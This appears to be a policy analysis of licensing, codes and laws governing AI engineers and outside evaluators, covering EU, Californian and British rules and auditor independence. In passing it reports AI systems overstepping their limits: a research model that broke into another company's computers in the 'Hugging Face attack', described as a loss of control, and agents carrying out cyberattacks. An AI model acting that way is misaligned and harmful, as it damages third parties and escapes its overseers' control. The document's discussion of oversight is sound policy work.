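Canada restricts the title "software engineer" more than the United States does. In 2023, after a dispute between the engineering regulator and technology companies, Alberta changed its law to let people use the title without a licence. AI companies would probably fight much harder against a rule about who may do the work than against one about job titles.

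The ACM's objection is the most serious one for AI. One of Schneier's readers made a similar point, that licensing works best once a field slows down and its members agree on good practice. Sharma replies that licensing would push engineers to agree, and that even an incomplete standard can forbid the worst behaviour. She is right that a profession can ban obvious negligence before it knows everything. But she wants prescriptive and meticulous standards, which require far more agreement than a short list of prohibitions.

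### Does licensing improve quality?

One of the most encouraging studies of licensing concerns midwives. Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by around 7%. Midwives' training varied enormously at the time, and simple precautions such as clean hands could save lives, so it is easy to see how licensing could help.

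Other studies are less encouraging. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new American Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Those from states with stricter licensing of dentists didn't have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more there. More recently, Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that customers cared far more about prices and reviews than about licences. Stricter licensing raised prices but didn't make customers more satisfied.

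These results can be reconciled because the midwifery study compared places that required a licence with places that didn't, while the dentistry study compared strict licensing with less strict licensing. A basic licence may keep out the most dangerous practitioners, and further requirements may then add little except cost. If so, an AI board should probably start with a short list of things every engineer must know and resist adding more courses.

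Sharma acknowledges that some licensing rules are absurd. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she notes that even harsh critics of licensing accept that it can be worthwhile, especially when customers can't judge the quality of the work. This concern applies more to AI than to haircuts, because customers can easily see when a haircut is bad.

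These studies can't show whether a licence would prevent a rare catastrophe. Researchers can count deaths in childbirth across hundreds of towns, but a licensing system for frontier AI might have to prevent a disaster that has never happened. A shortage of dentists is bad for people with toothache, but if licensing caused a shortage of AI engineers, people who want AI development to slow down might welcome it. The shortage could still do harm if frontier developers outbid universities and safety groups for the remaining engineers.

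Existing licensing boards offer mixed support for licensing AI engineers. Sharma cites complaints that medical boards are short of money and staff, and that they discipline doctors too slowly and secretly. Professionals have also used boards to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of dentists, told people without a dental licence to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could face a claim under competition law.

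Sharma wants the government to fund the AI board generously, open its disciplinary process to the public and supervise it closely. These precautions are sensible, but the board would still need investigators who understand frontier models, and the companies it investigated could offer those people several times the salary.

### Codes, oaths and certificates

Several measures weaker than licensing already exist or would be much easier to introduce. The ACM has a code of ethics, but McNamara and colleagues found no sign that showing it to developers changed their decisions. Mittelstadt cites a broader analysis of research on professional behaviour, which found that codes have an effect only if organisations make them part of their culture and enforce them.

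An oath is even easier to adopt than a code. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote one for AI practitioners in 2018, and supporters have since proposed a "Hinton Oath". A public promise might encourage people who already want to behave well, and it could give colleagues a shared way to raise concerns. But most American medical students swear an oath, and patients don't rely on it alone, because state boards can stop doctors from practising.

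The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme teaches people to assess AI systems for problems such as bias and poor privacy. Its certificate is evidence that someone has studied these subjects. The certificate can become a condition of employment without any change in the law if enough companies or customers ask for it.

In 2024 the British Computer Society argued that everyone in a high-stakes technology role, especially in AI, should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. The Society runs its own register, so it has an interest in the proposal. The main difference between registration and a licence is that people can do the work without registering unless an employer or the law requires it.

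| Measure | Usual penalty for breaking the rules | Can it exclude anyone from AI work? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM code | Expulsion from the association | No |
| An oath | Embarrassment | No |
| IEEE certification | Loss of the certificate | Only if employers or customers require one |
| British Computer Society registration | Removal from the register | Only if employers or the law require it |
| American engineering licence | A fine, suspension or loss of the licence | Only from work that the law reserves for licensed engineers |
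| Sharma's licence | A fine, suspension or loss of the licence | Yes, from building commercial AI products |

These measures do little to change incentives or authority as long as they remain voluntary. An engineer can cite the ACM code when she refuses an order, but her manager can still give the work to someone who doesn't know the code.

### Starting with the people at the controls

A government could require a licence for only some AI engineers. In the United States, the people who operate a nuclear reactor need a federal licence, but most of the plant's other workers don't. Operators must pass a written exam and a practical test, usually on a simulator of their own control room. They also have the authority to shut the reactor down if they think it is unsafe.

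The equivalent in AI would be a licence for people who supervise the largest training runs and the most dangerous tests. This would follow Mittelstadt's advice to start with high-risk systems, and it would cover research models that a company never plans to sell. A small board could examine each candidate individually because there would be so few. The board could start before the science of AI safety is complete. It could give candidates realistic test records with a warning hidden among them, and see who notices it and stops the run.

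Such a licence wouldn't determine who may release a model, because executives make that decision and wouldn't need one. It would also take time to introduce. Sharma told Gosier that professionalisation is "not a quick fix", and that engineers from different companies first need chances to meet, share information and learn from one another.

But the licence could have changed what OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June 2026, when they let the evaluation continue despite an alert. With their careers at stake, they would have had a strong reason to stop the test until they knew what the alert meant, even though the licence wouldn't have helped them interpret it.

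## What does the law require of developers and their evaluators?

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires AI engineers to pass an exam or hold a licence. Lawmakers have focused on what companies must document and report and, more recently, on the people who check the companies' work. The table compares how the main rules address competence.

| Rule | Whose competence it covers | What it requires |
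|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff of companies that supply or use AI | The company must support their learning, but nobody has to reach a particular level |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Teams that test the most capable models | Expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant experience |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody's | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
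| California's SB 813 | Outside evaluators who want the state's recognition | "Sufficient technical expertise", which the state has yet to define |
| California's AB 1405 | Outside auditors | Registration and independence |

### Europe's duty to teach staff

The European Union's AI Act came closest to making companies educate their employees. From February 2025, Article 4 required every company that supplied an AI system, or used one in its work, to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among its staff. Companies had to consider what their staff already knew and whom the system would affect.

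The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of the harm it can do. A hospital receptionist who knows that a chatbot can invent a drug dose has some AI literacy. An engineer who tests frontier models for deception needs much more, but the Act does not set a syllabus or an exam.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the AI literacy duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The final law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept a weaker version. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, according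 to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

A company might buy an online course that most of its staff click through without reading. A regulator could ask under the old wording whether the staff knew enough, but under the new wording the company can reply that it supported their learning by buying the course.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and especially burdened small ones. That is a good reason to relax the duty for a bakery that uses AI to plan its orders, but not for Google. Article 4 applies to both, and lawmakers could have kept the stricter wording for the largest developers. The change probably hasn't made frontier models more dangerous, though, because general awareness of risk did little to help the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment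 correct their biased data.

The same regulation contains a much tougher rule, which lawmakers added after AI tools for undressing people in photographs had spread. It bans companies from marketing a system that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. If a regulator applied this rule to a tool like Grok's image editor, the staff's ethics training wouldn't matter. But the preamble adds that safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The rule therefore requires competence indirectly, because a company is unlikely to meet that standard without somebody who knows the state of the art.

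### The European code for the most capable models

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter has the most specific standard of individual competence in any of these rules.

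Under the chapter, teams that test a model should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or recognised publications in a relevant area, designing a widely used test, and three years' practical experience in a relevant field. These standards apply to both the company's own testers and outsiders. A virologist could qualify to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it is less clear that twenty years in aviation safety would count. A company could therefore satisfy the code and still have the gap that David Robinson noticed at OpenAI.

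Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. They don't need them for a model that is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already passed an assessment. They can also go without if they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The second exception is realistic, but it means a shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from outside testing just when an unfamiliar danger appears.

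Under the code, companies must assign risk-taking and risk monitoring to different people. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. In 2026, OpenAI put its safety department under a vice president of research and safety, which appears to conflict with that rule, though the company may have given the monitoring role to someone else.

The chapter also covers risk culture, which overlaps with what safety engineers call safety culture. It suggests signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives that don't reward recklessness, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey at OpenAI would be useful evidence about Tomek Korbak's claim that his former colleagues are afraid to speak, although the company would run it itself.

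OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and so promised to give safety work adequate resources, although its safety team was reportedly tiny that year. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

European law has a larger gap before a product reaches the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before then. The Act's duties on model developers would therefore probably not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, although other laws prohibit breaking into another company's computers.

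### Whistleblowers and incident reports in American states

The United States has no comparable federal law. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require developers to test their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Meanwhile, states have written their own rules.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report certain serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. European law largely does not cover such internal use.

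SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

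An evaluator who discovers that her company is hiding a dangerous test result has strong legal protection if she reports it to the attorney general. Her protection is much weaker if she tells METR or an outside researcher, because SB 53 doesn't cover those conversations. It probably would not have covered Mikita Balesni, who was dismissed, for his contact with Ryan Greenblatt. The law also defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so someone who warned that a chatbot was too flattering would have to rely on California's general employment law, which protects people who report illegal conduct.

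SB 53 only partly addresses the lack of authority. It makes it safer for employees to report a danger, but it doesn't require anyone who receives the report to stop the launch.

Its rules on incident reports may also be too narrow. In September 2026 Newsom asked a group of experts whether to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control "such as the Hugging Face attack". The existing definition probably doesn't clearly cover that attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, since he would otherwise have had little reason to ask.

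New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish their safety protocols and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 is instead based on annual audits of frontier developers. Yearly audits suit a company's procedures, which change slowly, better than its models, which can change within months. OpenAI cancelled one model and released its replacement within seven weeks.

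### California's rules for evaluators

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, lets the state recognise expert evaluators as "independent verification organisations". A state agency must decide what these evaluators need to know and when they should lose their status. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

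But SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. An earlier draft gave developers a strong reason to do so. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That might have attracted many developers, but it would also have rewarded them for finding the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

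The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of whether a company's controls comply with state law must be registered, while California has no such registration requirement for AI engineers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. The law's official summary, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions fees, information and independence requirements for registration, but no test of skill. The law's definition also doesn't clearly cover an evaluator who studies whether a model can deceive people, if she isn't checking compliance with a state law.

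AB 1405 also became weaker in the legislature. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor could apply to the company immediately after finishing a favourable report, and AI companies can pay enough to make that tempting.

Newsom has tried to speed up the implementation of both laws. In an executive order, he directed the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

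### What the experts recommended in November

The order also asked for advice on whether frontier developers should have to keep evaluators in their offices, as OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily promised to do. On 18 November, the governor published his four experts' recommendations. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office.

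The governor's summary of the proposals, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), does not include a duty to keep evaluators on site. The experts did recommend compulsory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Evaluators could hardly test a model during training without considerable access to the company, so this might come close to embedding them. It would also cover research models before release, where the most serious failures of 2026 happened.

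Some of the other proposals go further than anything in current law. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of letting each company choose its own. It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also reports that the experts want companies to report serious incidents within 48 hours and whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees. Covering former employees matters because people who have resigned have been among the main sources of public information about safety problems.

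An emergency shutdown order would let the state stop a model, which even embedded evaluators cannot do. But the state could use this power well only if it had people who could recognize the danger quickly. A model that spends three days breaking into another company could do most of its damage before officials received a report.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, but Newsom will soon leave office, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide whether to sign anything they pass. In the week the report came out, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. If he wins, the threat of damages could change developers' incentives without any new rule about training or audits.

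### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government chose to build a profession of evaluators before requiring anyone to use them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out a plan to bring together companies, professional bodies and others to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills needed for AI assurance, which means checking whether a system is trustworthy and showing others the results. The code and the list would be a first step towards professional certification or registration. Starting with people makes sense, because a government can't certify a testing method until experts agree which methods work.

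According to the roadmap, Britain's AI assurance market includes 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent firms make up a relatively small part of it. A firm that checks whether a bank's loan software is fair can't necessarily test whether a frontier model would help someone attack a power grid.

Ministers also hoped the market could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035, partly by giving businesses the confidence to use more AI. A profession meant to build confidence might do useful work, but its customers would want reassurance, and evaluators of frontier AI sometimes need to be willing to alarm people.

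It is unclear whether the present ministers will carry out the plan. The government website now labels the roadmap as a paper of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", but that label only records a change of government and doesn't mean the policy was cancelled. In any case, the profession was meant to be voluntary, and the roadmap gave no evaluator the power to stop a release.

### Too few evaluators, and no agreed standards

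Lawmakers in Europe and America are relying on AI evaluators, a profession that barely exists. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, recommend that evaluators have access to experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, among other subjects, and that audits examine the incentives inside AI companies. Few organisations can do all of that, and those that can test frontier models compete for staff with the companies that build them.

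Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former State Department official who co-wrote the guidelines, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies that hire an evaluator to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that their staff may be less willing to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about companies that volunteer for tests as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

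Both could be right about different companies. Anthropic might learn more from an evaluator it invited than from one the state imposed, but for a company that would never invite one, a reluctant audit is no worse than none. The form of the law also matters. If it lists twenty documents to inspect, evaluators will inspect just those, whereas requiring them to explain why they believe a model is safe makes them think about that particular model.

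The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, raised a more basic objection while California was considering an early version of AB 1405 in 2025. It warned that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first point is fair, because accountants largely agree on what honest accounts look like, but evaluators don't yet agree on what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe. The cost is a serious problem for a start-up with ten employees, but not for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing.

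### Who should pay?

SB 813 lets evaluators take money from the companies they assess, provided they charge market rates and the payment doesn't depend on the result. These conditions bar a lab from paying more for a favorable report, but it can still replace an evaluator the year after a harsh one. An evaluator who earns $2 million a year from the lab would then lose that income. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs.

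More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 proposing that each lab give several groups of evaluators the same access as its own safety staff and let them keep full control over what they write. Using several groups would make it harder for a lab to silence one of them. But if they all used the same flawed test, they could miss the same danger. Caroline Siegel-Singh, who favours a common fund to pay evaluators, also wants them to share their results so that others can judge their work, which would help expose a shared mistake.

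According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, California's experts found in 2025 that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, and suggested a legal safe harbour to protect them. This would let a researcher probe a public chatbot for dangerous behaviour without the company's permission and without fear of losing her account. It wouldn't help her test a model the company hadn't released.

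The 2026 group went further and suggested that California license its verification organisations and consider having officials assign them to companies. It also proposed funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive, which could discourage companies from getting audited unless the law required it.

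Good evidence from another industry shows that changing how auditors are assigned and paid can make their reports more accurate. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

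Anthropic supports a common fund, so at least one frontier developer accepts part of this remedy. The rest would be harder to copy. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again to see whether the first reading was honest, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random. If only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and several already work for the labs, California will have few evaluators to choose from.
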